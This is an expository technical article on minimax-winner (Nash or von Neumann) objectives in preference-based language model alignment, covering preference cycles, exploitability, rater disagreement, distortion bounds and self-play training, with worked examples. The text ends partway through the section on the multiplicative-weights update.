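# Worst-case win rates in preference-based alignment: what minimax policies guarantee, and whether the guarantee survives a learned preference model

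## What does it mean to maximise the worst-case win rate?

Preference-based alignment methods train language models on human comparisons. A rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer that raters pick. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first converts the comparisons into a numerical score and then trains the model to score highly. A newer group of methods drops the score and trains the model to win the comparisons directly, aiming for a model that no competing way of answering would beat more than half the time.

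In game theory, maximising the worst-case win rate is a problem with two players. Each player chooses a way of answering prompts, and their payoff is the chance that a rater prefers their answer to the other player's. One player's gain is the other's loss. The goal is to find the way of answering that has the highest win rate against whichever opponent is hardest for it to beat. Voting theorists described the same solution in the 1960s as a way of settling elections in which every candidate loses to some other candidate.

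### Comparisons, policies and scores

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. The approach is useful because most people can tell which of two answers to an open-ended question is better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual data as a long list of records, each containing a prompt x, the response a rater preferred, and the response the rater rejected.

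A few terms recur throughout. A policy is a rule that gives, for each prompt, a probability for every possible response. A language model is a policy, since it samples its text and can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. A preference model is a function P(y≻y′ | x), the probability that a rater prefers response y to response y′ on prompt x. The true preference model describes the raters themselves; a learned one is an estimate that someone has fitted to data. Ties count as half a win for each side, so a response has probability one half against itself, and the two directions of any comparison sum to one:

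P(y≻y′ | x) = 1 − P(y′≻y | x).

Most of the argument below depends on this property, called antisymmetry. A learned model that is biased towards the first response presented would violate it, but averaging the model's output over both presentation orders restores it.

Ordinary RLHF makes a much stronger assumption, the Bradley-Terry model. Under it each response has a single score r(x, y), and only the difference between two scores matters:

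P(y≻y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of log 9, about 2.2, gives 0.9. Developers choose the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, and the resulting scoring function is called the reward model. They then train the policy to earn a high expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is called the reference policy. This KL penalty is a weight τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The rest of this discussion sets τ to zero, because the guarantee is easiest to see without the penalty.

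When raters disagree, a reward model has to reconcile their preferences in a single score for each response. Halpern and colleagues show that in an idealised case, where the preference probabilities are known exactly and every response can take any score, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda score. A response's Borda score is its average chance of beating a rival drawn from the distribution that supplied the comparisons. The reward model therefore favours responses that do well on average against those rivals, even if they lose badly to a specific one.

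### The win rate and its minimum

The alternative keeps the pairwise probabilities and compares whole policies with them. For policies π and π′, the win rate on prompt x is the probability that a rater prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′:

P(π≻π′ | x) = Σ_y Σ_y′ π(y | x) π′(y′ | x) P(y≻y′ | x).

Averaging over the prompts that users send gives the overall win rate P(π≻π′). Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, make the following the objective of training:

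max over π of min over π′ of P(π≻π′).

The inner minimum is the worst-case win rate of π, its lowest win rate against any opponent. The outer maximum is attained by the policy with the highest worst-case win rate. This contest between policies is called the preference game, and a policy that solves it is a minimax winner, also called a von Neumann winner, a maximal lottery or a Nash policy.

"All opponents" sounds like an unmanageable set, since it contains every probability distribution over every possible text. Linearity cuts it down. With π fixed, the win rate against an opponent mixture on a given prompt is a weighted average of the win rates against the single responses in it:

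P(π≻π′ | x) = Σ_y′ π′(y′ | x) P(π≻y′ | x).

A policy's win rate against a mixture of responses is a weighted average of its win rates against each one, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. If π wins 45 percent of the time against its strongest single rival, mixing in other responses cannot push that below 45 percent. Checking the guarantee on a prompt therefore takes only one win rate per response. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) define their randomised choice as one that wins at least half the time against every single action, and they note that the same then holds against any randomised opponent.

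So the opponent gains nothing from mixing, but the learner can gain a great deal. Against a fixed opponent, the learner would not need to randomise, because its win rate is also linear in its own probabilities, so some single response does at least as well as any blend. But the worst-case opponent adapts to the policy. If the learner always gives the same response, the opponent can choose whichever rival beats it most heavily, whereas spreading probability over several responses can leave the opponent no reply that beats them all. The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the learner's probabilities, provided it chooses its own response before seeing the one the learner has drawn.

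### One prompt or the average prompt?

The objective averages over prompts, but a policy with an overall worst-case win rate of one half also reaches one half on every prompt that has positive probability. This holds if policies can choose their response probabilities on each prompt independently. Suppose the policy's worst-case win rate were below one half on one of these prompts. An opponent could play the damaging response there and copy the policy everywhere else, which would tie the other prompts at one half. The average would then fall below one half. Munos and colleagues assume that every prompt has positive probability, so in their setting the result covers all prompts.

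The argument fails when the class of policies is restricted. Suppose half of all prompts ask for an explanation and half ask for a quick fact, and the only available policies are "always long", "always short" and random mixtures of them. Raters prefer the long answer 90 percent of the time on explanations and the short answer 70 percent of the time on facts. "Always long" then beats "always short" in (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 60 percent of comparisons, so it is the minimax winner within the class, even though it loses to "always short" 70 percent of the time on factual prompts.

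Against an opponent from outside the class that gives long explanations but short factual answers, "always long" would have an average win rate of 0.4, and no mixture of the two permitted policies does better. Dudík and colleagues define their guarantee for this kind of setting, with a chosen class of policies, opponents from the same class and an average over contexts. A language model lies between the extremes. It can respond differently to every prompt, but all its responses depend on the same weights, so training cannot adjust its response to each prompt separately. The prompt-by-prompt reading is therefore an idealisation, which becomes more accurate the more flexible the model is.

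Restricting the class of policies causes a second difficulty. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that the class is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of the output distributions of any two of its policies. Under that assumption, a random choice among policies is always equivalent to a single policy in the class. Without it, a minimax winner may exist only as a lottery over several policies, with a new policy drawn for each prompt.

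### Why the best possible figure is one half

No policy can have a worst-case win rate above one half, because the possible opponents of any policy π include π itself. By antisymmetry, P(π≻π) = 1 − P(π≻π), so π's win rate against itself is one half. The worst-case win rate is the minimum over all opponents, so it cannot be higher than this.

Showing that some policy attains one half takes more. The tool is von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. It applies when the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities and the set of responses is finite, and responses from a model with a fixed vocabulary and a length limit do form a finite set. According to the theorem, moving first costs nothing so long as both players may randomise:

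max over π of min over π′ of P(π≻π′) = min over π′ of max over π of P(π≻π′).

On the right-hand side, the learner moves second and knows the opponent's policy. Whatever that policy is, the learner can copy it and get a win rate of one half, so the right-hand side is at least one half. By the theorem, the left-hand side, where the learner moves first, is also at least one half. The previous argument showed that it is at most one half, so the best worst-case win rate is exactly one half.

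Both directions of the argument rely on copying, but copying alone achieves little, because a learner who must commit first has nobody to copy. The minimax theorem removes that disadvantage. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) uses the same two steps, a minimax theorem and a copying player, to bound the value of a more general game in which the model draws k responses and its opponent draws ℓ. Swamy and colleagues also prove that if two policies form an equilibrium, both players using the same one, whichever it is, is also an equilibrium, so it makes sense to speak of one minimax winner rather than a pair of strategies.

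Because the best value is known in advance, distance from it is a natural measure of failure. The exploitability of a policy is one half minus its worst-case win rate:

exploitability(π) = 1/2 − min over π′ of P(π≻π′).

Exploitability is zero for a minimax winner and positive for every other policy. An exploitability of 0.1 means that some opponent beats the policy 60 percent of the time.

Papers report exploitability on different scales, so comparing their figures without converting them can introduce an error of a factor of four. Many use the duality gap, which is the highest win rate any opponent achieves against π minus the lowest win rate π achieves against any opponent. This gap is twice the exploitability. Dudík and colleagues score a certain win as +1 and a certain loss as −1, so their "ε-approximate" winner has an exploitability of at most ε/2. Swamy and colleagues use both the duality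 gap and the −1 to +1 scale, so their ε corresponds to an exploitability of at most ε/4.

### A cycle of three responses

Consider one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C, with these preference probabilities:

P(A≻B) = 0.6, P(B≻C) = 0.7, P(C≻A) = 0.9.

A preference cycle is a sequence of three or more responses in which a majority prefers each response to the next, and the last to the first. For example, majorities might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A.

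We can find the minimax winner from the margins, where a margin is the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss. The margins are 0.2 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C and 0.8 for C over A. The policy plays the three responses with probabilities a, b and c, which we find by requiring the policy to tie with each response.

Against A, the losses come from playing B and the gains from playing C. They cancel when 0.2b = 0.8c, so B must appear four times as often as C. Against B, the gains come from A and the losses from C, and they cancel when 0.2a = 0.4c, so A must appear twice as often as C. The probabilities are therefore in the ratio 2 : 4 : 1, which gives

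a = 2/7, b = 4/7, c = 1/7.

Each response gets weight proportional to the margin between the other two. The win rates confirm the result:

- against A: (2/7)(0.5) + (4/7)(0.4) + (1/7)(0.9) = 3.5/7 = 0.5
- against B: (2/7)(0.6) + (4/7)(0.5) + (1/7)(0.3) = 3.5/7 = 0.5
- against C: (2/7)(0.1) + (4/7)(0.7) + (1/7)(0.5) = 3.5/7 = 0.5

By linearity, every mixture of A, B and C also has a win rate of exactly one half against this policy. Any fixed choice has a lower worst-case win rate, as does an even split among the three.

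| Policy | Win rate against A | Against B | Against C | Worst case | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Always B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Always C | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| One third each | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 2/7, 4/7, 1/7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The table also shows why the minimax theorem needs randomised policies. If both players had to name a single response, the learner could secure a win rate of only 0.4 by moving first and choosing B, but could always get at least 0.6 by moving second. When both players can randomise, the learner can guarantee one half in either order.

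Reward-based training would produce a different policy. If the comparisons sample the three responses evenly, with self-comparisons counting as ties, the Borda scores are 0.40 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.57 for C. The fitted reward ranks C first, mostly because C beats A so often, and a policy that maximises this reward without any penalty always answers C, even though raters prefer B to C 70 percent of the time. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the Bradley-Terry model does not fit the preferences exactly, the gaps between the fitted scores also depend on how often each response appears in the data. In this cycle, the ranking depends on those frequencies too. If the comparisons drew A, B and C with probabilities 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7, all three Borda scores would be one half and the fitted reward would be the same for all three responses.

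The mixture's guarantee holds against an opponent who knows the policy, but here too it fails if the opponent can read each answer before choosing a reply. Such an opponent would meet A with C, B with A and C with B. That would reduce the win rate of the 2/7, 4/7, 1/7 mixture to 0.3, which is less than "always B" guarantees.

The weighting rule holds for any three-response cycle. Swamy and colleagues give an example in which a beats b with probability 0.7, b always beats c, and c always beats a. The margins are 0.4, 1 and 1, so the rule gives weights of 5/12 to a, 5/12 to b and 1/6 to c, which matches the minimax winner they report. The weights depend on the exact probabilities, not just on which response wins each pair, so an error in one estimated probability changes them.

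A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people and three responses. From best to worst, one person ranks the responses 3, 1, 2; another ranks them 2, 3, 1; and the last ranks them 1, 2, 3. Two of the three people prefer response 1 to response 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1.

Disagreement among consistent raters can only make a cycle so strong, though. A consistent ranking of A, B and C can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so if every rater is consistent, the three probabilities sum to at most 2. In the worked example they sum to 2.2, so at least a fifth of the judgements would have to come from people whose own preferences are cyclic, perhaps because they attend to accuracy in one pair and to tone in another. The solution is computed the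 same way whether or not the raters are consistent.

### When one response beats all the others

Preferences often have no cycle at the top. If one response wins more than half the time against each of the others, voting theorists call it a Condorcet winner, and the unique minimax winner is the policy that always chooses it. This policy has a worst-case win rate of one half, because the response ties with itself and beats every other response. Any other policy gives some probability to responses that lose to the Condorcet winner, so it wins less than half the time against it.

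Under the Bradley-Terry model, a single reward explains all the preferences, so the response with the highest reward beats every response with a lower one. Maximising reward and maximising the worst-case win rate then lead to the same policy, or to the same set of policies if several responses share the top reward. In this sense, the newer objective generalises ordinary reward-based training.

However, the two objectives are only guaranteed to agree if the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses. Munos and colleagues show this with three responses that fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly, with scores of 0, log 9 and log 2. If the policy is unrestricted, both objectives choose the second response. If it must play the first response exactly twice as often as the second, expected reward is highest when it plays the first two thirds of the time and the second one third. The worst-case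 win rate is highest when it always plays the third, which beats the reward-maximising policy with probability 50/99. The margin is tiny, but it shows that the two objectives can differ even when a single reward explains every preference. They differ because expected reward averages scores, so a very high score can offset a frequent low one, while a win rate counts each comparison as at most one win.

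Policies can also form a cycle even when individual responses do not. In another example from Munos and colleagues, the responses are the numbers 1 to 9 and the higher number always wins. One policy picks with equal probability from 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and another from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. The minimax winner is still the policy that always answers 9. A cycle among a few trained models therefore doesn't show that the best policy must randomise, because a single response that none of them gives reliably may beat them all.

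The most detailed figures in this literature on how often randomising is needed come from web search. Dudík and colleagues took 136 ranking rules from a public search dataset, simulated users' clicks to decide which of two rules won, and sampled subsets of the rules. The chance that a subset had a Condorcet winner dropped rapidly as the subset grew. Still, among more than a million sampled preference tables, none had a minimax winner that spread its probability over more than five rules, and the great majority used one or three.

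If responses to a prompt behave like search rules, a minimax policy would usually give a single answer and occasionally mix a few. That assumption may well fail, because simulated clicks are not human judgements about text and a language model chooses among vastly more than 136 responses.

Dudík and colleagues also show that the minimax winner can exclude the popular favourite. In their constructed example with five options, the fourth has the best Borda score and wins the most pairwise contests, yet the minimax winner never plays it. The minimax winner plays the first three options with equal probability, and these form a cycle. The fourth option beats two of them with probability 0.6 but loses to the other with probability 0.75, so an opponent can exploit a policy that always plays the fourth by always playing that other option.

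### From voting theory to language models

Halpern and colleagues credit the idea to the French mathematician Germain Kreweras, writing in 1965, and its systematic development to Peter Fishburn in 1984. According to a note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026), Kreweras proposed a majoritarian version, which uses only the direction of each majority. Fishburn's maximal lotteries also use the margins. In the cycle above, the majoritarian version would play A, B and C equally often, and ignoring the margins would give it an exploitability of 0.07, as shown in the table.

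Maximal lotteries attracted voting theorists because an election can produce a cycle, which every deterministic rule must break somewhere but a lottery need not. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) gives the strongest case for them, based on two requirements. Population-consistency requires that if two groups of voters separately arrive at the same result, the combined group should arrive at it too. Composition-consistency requires, among other things, that adding copies of a candidate should not affect the outcome. No rule without lotteries satisfies both, and the only rule with lotteries that does is the one that returns all maximal lotteries.

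These arguments concern fairness and coherence among voters. They were not designed with a trained model in mind, and they give no method for finding the solution when the candidates are all possible texts.

Computer scientists came to the same solution through a learning problem, the dueling bandit, which Yue and colleagues formalised in 2009. A learner repeatedly picks two options, sees which one wins, and tries to discover the best. Most early work assumed that a Condorcet winner existed. Dudík and colleagues dropped the assumption in 2015, named the solution after von Neumann, and extended it to choices that depend on context, such as a search user's query. This problem is very close to preference-based training of a language model, with a prompt in place of the query and a response in place of the search ranking. Voting theorists can take the preference table as given, but Dudík and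 colleagues had only noisy comparisons, so they had to bound how far from optimal a policy could be after a finite number of them.

Researchers applied this objective to alignment in 2023 and 2024. Wang, Liu and Jin treated RLHF with general preferences as a search for an equilibrium between two policies. Munos and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in 2023, applied the objective to language models and tested it on text summarisation. Swamy and colleagues, working at the same time, preferred the name "minimax winner" because of its older roots in social choice, and ran their experiments on simulated control tasks and small discrete problems. Finding the solution is a routine linear programme for a short list of candidate responses, but not for all the texts a model could write. The Munos and Swamy papers both approach it by self-play, in which a policy trains against versions of itself.

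*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses the same solution to compare entire AI models. The result is a weighting over the models that no single model or mixture of models can beat in expectation.

In an election the payoffs are the votes, but for language models Munos and colleagues take the payoffs from a learned preference model, because raters cannot judge the millions of answers sampled during training. Their theory applies to whatever function supplies the probabilities, so a policy that solves this game has a worst-case win rate of one half according to the learned model. Its win rate with actual raters depends on how closely the learned probabilities match the true ones.

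## What does a guaranteed win rate of one half leave out?

Suppose for now that the preference probabilities are exactly right, so a minimax winner wins at least half of its comparisons with any opponent when actual raters judge them. Even then, the win rate only measures how responses compare with one another. It also averages over all raters and counts weak and strong preferences equally.

### Unbeaten is not the same as good

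If a model could give only three answers to a medical question, and all three contained the same dangerous error, raters would still prefer some of them to others. The preference game would still have a minimax winner, and its worst-case win rate would still be exactly one half. The same is true of any other set of responses, so this win rate does not show whether a model is excellent or only the best of a bad set. Nor does it rise as the available responses improve, because the opponents improve too.

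The guarantee's value depends on which opponents it covers. If they include every text a model could write, one half is a demanding standard, since the best possible answers are among them. But "best" here means best in the raters' judgement. If most raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the guarantee does not prevent the minimax winner from giving the wrong one.

Reward models have the same limitation. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) that the best-fitting scores for a set of comparisons are unique only up to a constant shift, so adding ten to every score changes no predicted choice. Measuring absolute quality requires something outside the comparisons, such as a factual check or an opponent of known quality. For example, a win rate of one half against answers written by experts would give evidence of absolute quality that a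 worst-case win rate of one half does not.

### Raters who lose every comparison

Suppose 60 percent of raters always prefer response A to response B, and the other 40 percent always prefer B. Response A wins 60 percent of comparisons, so the minimax winner always answers A. Against an opponent that always answers B, its overall win rate of 60 percent satisfies the guarantee, even though it loses every comparison judged by the minority.

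No policy that gives a single response can guarantee both groups a win rate of one half. Let a be the probability that the policy answers A. An opponent that always answers A limits the policy's win rate among the majority to a/2, and an opponent that always answers B limits the policy's win rate among the minority to (1 − a)/2. These limits add to one half, so at least one group has a guarantee of a quarter or less.

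A policy can still sometimes give the minority its preferred answer. If it answers A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, its worst-case win rate falls only from 0.50 to 0.46. The minimax objective rules out that trade, however much the minority would gain.

The main argument for siding with the majority is consistency. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five raters. Two of them rank three responses 1, 2, 3, and the other three rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 3 beats each of the others by three votes to two, so the minimax winner is the policy that always gives it. Reward-based training chooses response 1, which has a higher average win rate because all five raters prefer it to response 2.

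Someone looking for a compromise might prefer response 1, because every rater puts it first or second, while two of the five put response 3 last. But removing response 2, which nobody ranks first, makes reward-based training switch from response 1 to response 3, even though no rater has changed their mind about those two. The minimax winner is response 3 with or without response 2.

### Letting the user choose among several responses

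A model that can show more than one response does not have to choose between A and B. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, the model draws k responses and the user picks a favourite. The objective is the probability that a random user likes at least one of them as much as the opponent's response. Alignment is "universal" in the limit, as k grows and this probability approaches one. For any fixed k, the probability is still an average over users, so it does not guarantee every user a response they like that much.

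The achievable rate follows from a symmetry argument. Let the model draw k responses and let an opponent draw ℓ responses independently from the same policy. The k + ℓ draws are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them does not change any probability. A given user's favourite is therefore equally likely to be any one of the draws, if chance settles ties. The model holds k of the k + ℓ draws, so it has the favourite with probability

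k/(k + ℓ).

This is true for every user, and so for any mixture of users.

So far the opponent has copied the model's policy. To cover other opponents, the paper proves that the model's win rate is concave in its own probabilities and convex in the opponent's, so a minimax theorem applies. The copying argument then shows that some policy wins at least k/(k + ℓ) of the time against ℓ independent draws from any other policy. With one response each, this rate is one half. No higher rate can be guaranteed in general, because users who are indifferent between all responses will pick one of the model's with this probability.

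An opponent that chooses its ℓ responses as a coordinated set may do better. The proven guarantee is then (k + 1 − ℓ)/(k + 1). With four responses against the opponent's two, this guarantee is three fifths instead of two thirds.

Policies trained for a single response can gain nothing from extra draws. In the 60/40 example, ten draws from the minimax winner are ten copies of A, so the win rate against B stays at 60 percent. With a 51 percent majority, it would stay at 51 percent however many responses the user saw.

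The best policy for two draws instead answers A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent. Against an opponent that always answers B, it wins 98.7 percent of the time among users who prefer A and 18.7 percent among users who prefer B, with ties broken at random. Its overall win rate is 0.6 × 0.987 + 0.4 × 0.187, or two thirds, the same as against an opponent that always answers A.

A policy designed for many draws may do badly when users see only one response. With a policy designed for nine draws, the proven guarantee then drops from 90 percent to 10 percent. Small minorities can also lose out. If 90 percent of users prefer A and 10 percent prefer B, a model that shows nine copies of A already meets the 90 percent target. The results also assume that users read every response or that a reliable selector picks for them. The paper does not test any of this on language models.

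### How often do preferences form a cycle?

The minimax winner varies its answers when no response beats all the others. If there are no exact ties, the preferences then contain a cycle, and the policy mixes at least three responses. Liu and colleagues calculate how often this happens under several assumptions about raters and argue that the mixing would preserve minority preferences.

With three responses there are six possible rankings. When Liu and colleagues chose the share of raters holding each ranking at random, about 6 percent of the resulting populations had a cycle. Longer lists make cycles much more likely. If at least three raters each choose a ranking of n responses uniformly and independently, the probability of a cycle is at least

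1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. It approaches one exponentially fast as n grows.

They prove a similar result for the Luce model, in which some responses are more popular than others. Each response has a positive weight, and a rater builds a ranking by repeatedly picking from the remaining responses with probability proportional to weight. The result requires the weights to stay within fixed limits, and its constants depend on those limits and on the number of raters.

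A cycle among weak responses does not affect the minimax winner, so the probability that one response beats all the others is more relevant. Under the same assumptions, and ignoring logarithmic factors, this probability shrinks like n^(−1/2) with three raters and n^(−2/3) with five. The rate approaches 1/n as the number of raters grows.

These results are for panels of a fixed size, which limits how far they apply to people in general. In the Luce model, another form of the Bradley-Terry model, a rater ranks response i above response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λ is a response's weight. In a very large population, the majority would therefore favour the response with the higher weight, and unequal weights could never produce a cycle. The cycles come from small groups of raters whose votes happen to depart from these probabilities. A policy that mixes responses because three raters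 formed a cycle by chance is not representing a minority in any useful sense.

There is also direct evidence of cycles, though it comes from automated judges. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, sampled several responses to each of 100 prompts and had a language model compare them in pairs. With enough responses per prompt, the judge's preferences often contained cycles, and often no response beat all the others. Both problems became less common, but did not disappear, when the judge assessed each item on a checklist separately instead of giving one overall verdict.

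### Several criteria at once

The checklist result suggests that some cycles arise from combining several criteria into one judgement. One can instead keep a separate preference model for each criterion. Bhatia and colleagues proposed in 2020 then choosing the policy that maximises its lowest win rate over all opponents and criteria. They called such a policy a Blackwell winner, after the mathematician David Blackwell.

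A guarantee of one half is no longer achievable in general. Suppose A always wins on thoroughness and B always wins on brevity. The two criteria replace the two groups of raters in the earlier example, and the same calculation gives a best possible guarantee of one quarter. A policy that moved second could guarantee one half by copying its opponent and tying on both criteria. The minimax theorem fails because the best guarantee now depends on who moves first.

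The minimax theorem fails with several criteria because the opponent chooses the criterion as well as the response. The opponent can threaten the policy on thoroughness by answering A or on brevity by answering B, but mixing A and B does not strengthen either threat. Proofs that self-play works for a single criterion depend on the minimax theorem, so they do not carry over directly to several criteria.

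Zhang and colleagues get round this by making the opponent pay a KL penalty, with weight τ, for leaving the reference policy. They call the resulting solution the Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner. The penalty makes the opponent's best reply easy to write down. For criterion j, the reply gives each response y′ a probability proportional to

π_ref(y′) exp(−P^j(π≻y′)/τ),

where π_ref is the reference policy and P^j is the win rate on that criterion. In other words, the opponent takes the reference policy and shifts probability towards responses that beat π.

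Substituting this reply into the objective gives a single value for each criterion:

−τ log E[exp(−P^j(π≻y′)/τ)], with y′ drawn from the reference policy.

The training algorithm, PROSPER, estimates these values from samples, finds the lowest one for each prompt, and updates the policy to raise it, without training a second model as the opponent. The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee, because the penalty makes the opponent less likely to use strong responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

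Zhang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on prompts that each had their own checklist, using a larger Qwen model as the judge. On new prompts, the judge chose the trained model's responses over the original model's about three quarters of the time, and over those of a model trained on a weighted sum of checklist scores about two thirds of the time.

The benefit of keeping the criteria separate was less consistent. PROSPER scored 49.2 on the Arena-Hard chat benchmark, against 44.2 for a version that used one overall verdict. On AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, the scores were 55.4 and 55.3, and the single-verdict version was slightly ahead after a correction for length. Another language model judged the responses on both benchmarks, so the results do not show that human raters would notice a difference. They also do not measure the lowest win rate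 against an opponent trained to find weaknesses.

A single overall verdict also has an advantage in principle, because raters decide how much each criterion matters. Maximising the lowest win rate across a checklist protects every item equally, so a point about formatting can outweigh one about accuracy.

### How much people care

The majority in the 60/40 example might hardly care, valuing A at 0.1 and B at 0, while the minority values B at 1 and A at 0. The average value would then be 0.06 for A and 0.40 for B, but the minimax winner would still always answer A.

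Gölz and colleagues measure this kind of loss with distortion, a quantity they adapt from voting theory. For a given population of raters, they divide the highest average utility any policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy a method produces. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method may deliver only half the achievable utility.

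In their model, each rater assigns every response a utility u between 0 and 1, and chooses x over y with probability

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))).

The parameter β is the same for all raters and determines how reliably they choose what they prefer. At β = log 99 (about 4.6), a rater picks a response worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1 percent of the time. Raters who barely care choose almost at random, so vote shares contain some information about the strength of preferences. The raters in the 60/40 example always choose their favourite, so their votes don't show how strongly they prefer it.

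The bound on the minimax winner's distortion comes from the shape of σ. Its slope is steepest at zero, where it equals 1/4. Let s = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β, the average slope between 0 and β. Because σ flattens as it moves away from zero and utilities are never negative, every rater satisfies

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))) − 1/2 ≤ β(u(x)/4 − s·u(y)).

The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so the inequality survives averaging over raters and over responses. Let U(π) be the average utility of the minimax winner π, and U(π*) that of the best policy π*. Then

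P(π≻π*) − 1/2 ≤ β(U(π)/4 − s·U(π*)).

The minimax winner wins at least half the time against every policy, including π*, so the left-hand side is at least zero. Rearranging gives

U(π*)/U(π) ≤ 1/(4s) = (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

The table applies this formula to three levels of reliability. Reward-based training without a KL penalty has a proven upper limit equal to the square of the same expression.

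| Chance of choosing a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | β | Distortion of the minimax winner | Upper limit for reward-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

In the middle row, the minimax winner provides at least 43 percent of the best achievable average utility.

No method can improve on the minimax figure if each rater supplies only one comparison. Suppose β = 4.6 and 19 percent of raters value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 81 percent value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Every pair of responses then ties almost exactly, so the special response can't be identified from the comparisons, even though its average utility is about 2.3 times that of any other. Much of the utility is therefore lost because of the data, and a different training objective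 could not recover it.

For large β, reward-based training without a penalty has a distortion of at least about β, roughly double the minimax figure. When the policy must stay close to a reference policy, the minimax bound still holds relative to the best policy within the same distance of it, but the distortion of reward-based training can grow exponentially with β.

The exponential case depends on most of the comparisons involving a response c that the reference policy almost never gives. The fitted scores of two other responses, a and b, then mainly reflect how each performs against c. A tiny group that loves b can raise b's score above a's, even though a has a much higher average utility, and the policy then has to choose between a and b. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether such large losses can occur when the comparisons come from the reference policy. All of these figures are worst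 cases, not estimates for typical raters.

The case for ignoring strength of preference is that accounting for it requires a common scale. Distortion assumes that one person's utility of 1 is worth the same as another's, and that zero has a fixed meaning. Adding 1 to every utility in the example with the special response would leave every choice unchanged but reduce the ratio from 2.3 to 1.1. The model also treats inconsistent choices as a sign of weak preferences, when the rater may be tired or distracted. The minimax winner depends only on the choice probabilities, so it needs no common scale. A developer who wanted to give strong preferences more weight would have to ask raters how much they care and then decide how to compare their answers.

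## How does self-play training arrive at such a policy?

We could find the minimax winner of the three-response cycle with a few lines of algebra, but a language model can produce too many texts to list in a preference table. Self-play instead builds the policy gradually, in rounds. In each round, the current policy writes several answers to each prompt, a judge compares them with one another, and training makes the answers that won more often a little more likely.

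A learner that always switched to the best reply to its last policy would cycle forever from C to B to A and back to C. Self-play avoids this by taking small steps and averaging over rounds. The proof that this works depends on a quantity called regret.

### Regret and the self-play proof

Suppose a learner chooses a policy πₜ in each of T rounds and sees only afterwards what each policy would have earned in that round. Regret is the total that the best single policy would have earned over all T rounds, minus the total the learner earned. With a no-regret algorithm, regret per round tends to zero as T grows. This must hold for every sequence of payoffs, including payoffs that depend on the learner's own earlier choices, as they do in self-play.

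In self-play, let the payoff of a policy π in round t be its win rate against the current policy, minus one half. The current policy ties with itself, so the learner earns exactly zero in every round. Its regret is therefore

Reg(T) = max over π of Σₜ [P(π≻πₜ) − 1/2].

Let π̄ be the average policy, which picks one of the T rounds at random for each prompt and answers with that round's policy. Win rates are linear in the opponent's probabilities, so the average of P(π≻πₜ) over the rounds is P(π≻π̄). Dividing by T gives

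Reg(T)/T = max over π of P(π≻π̄) − 1/2 = exploitability(π̄).

An algorithm's regret per round equals the exploitability of its average policy, so if regret per round is at most 0.01, no opponent beats the average policy more than 51 percent of the time.

Swamy and colleagues call their version of this method Self-Play Preference Optimization, or SPO. Their Theorem 2.3 states that if a no-regret algorithm plays against its own policies, the average policy is a 2Reg(T)/T-approximate minimax winner. The factor of two comes from an older method in which two learners train against each other. There, the duality gap of the two average policies equals the sum of the learners' regrets divided by T. If both learners start from the same policy, antisymmetry gives them the same payoffs, so they make the same updates and stay identical. One learner can therefore replace both, and because the two regrets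 are equal, the gap is 2Reg(T)/T.

Self-play therefore drops the second learner without losing accuracy, and the paper's approximation error is still four times the exploitability. A developer does not have to keep a second large model in memory or deal with the instability of training two models against each other.

### One update on the three-response cycle

The theorem works with any no-regret algorithm. The usual choice is multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997. Its update is

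πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) exp(η P(y≻πₜ)) / Zₜ,

where η is the step size and Zₜ is whatever number makes the new probabilities sum to one. A response with a higher win rate against the current policy gains probability relative to the others.

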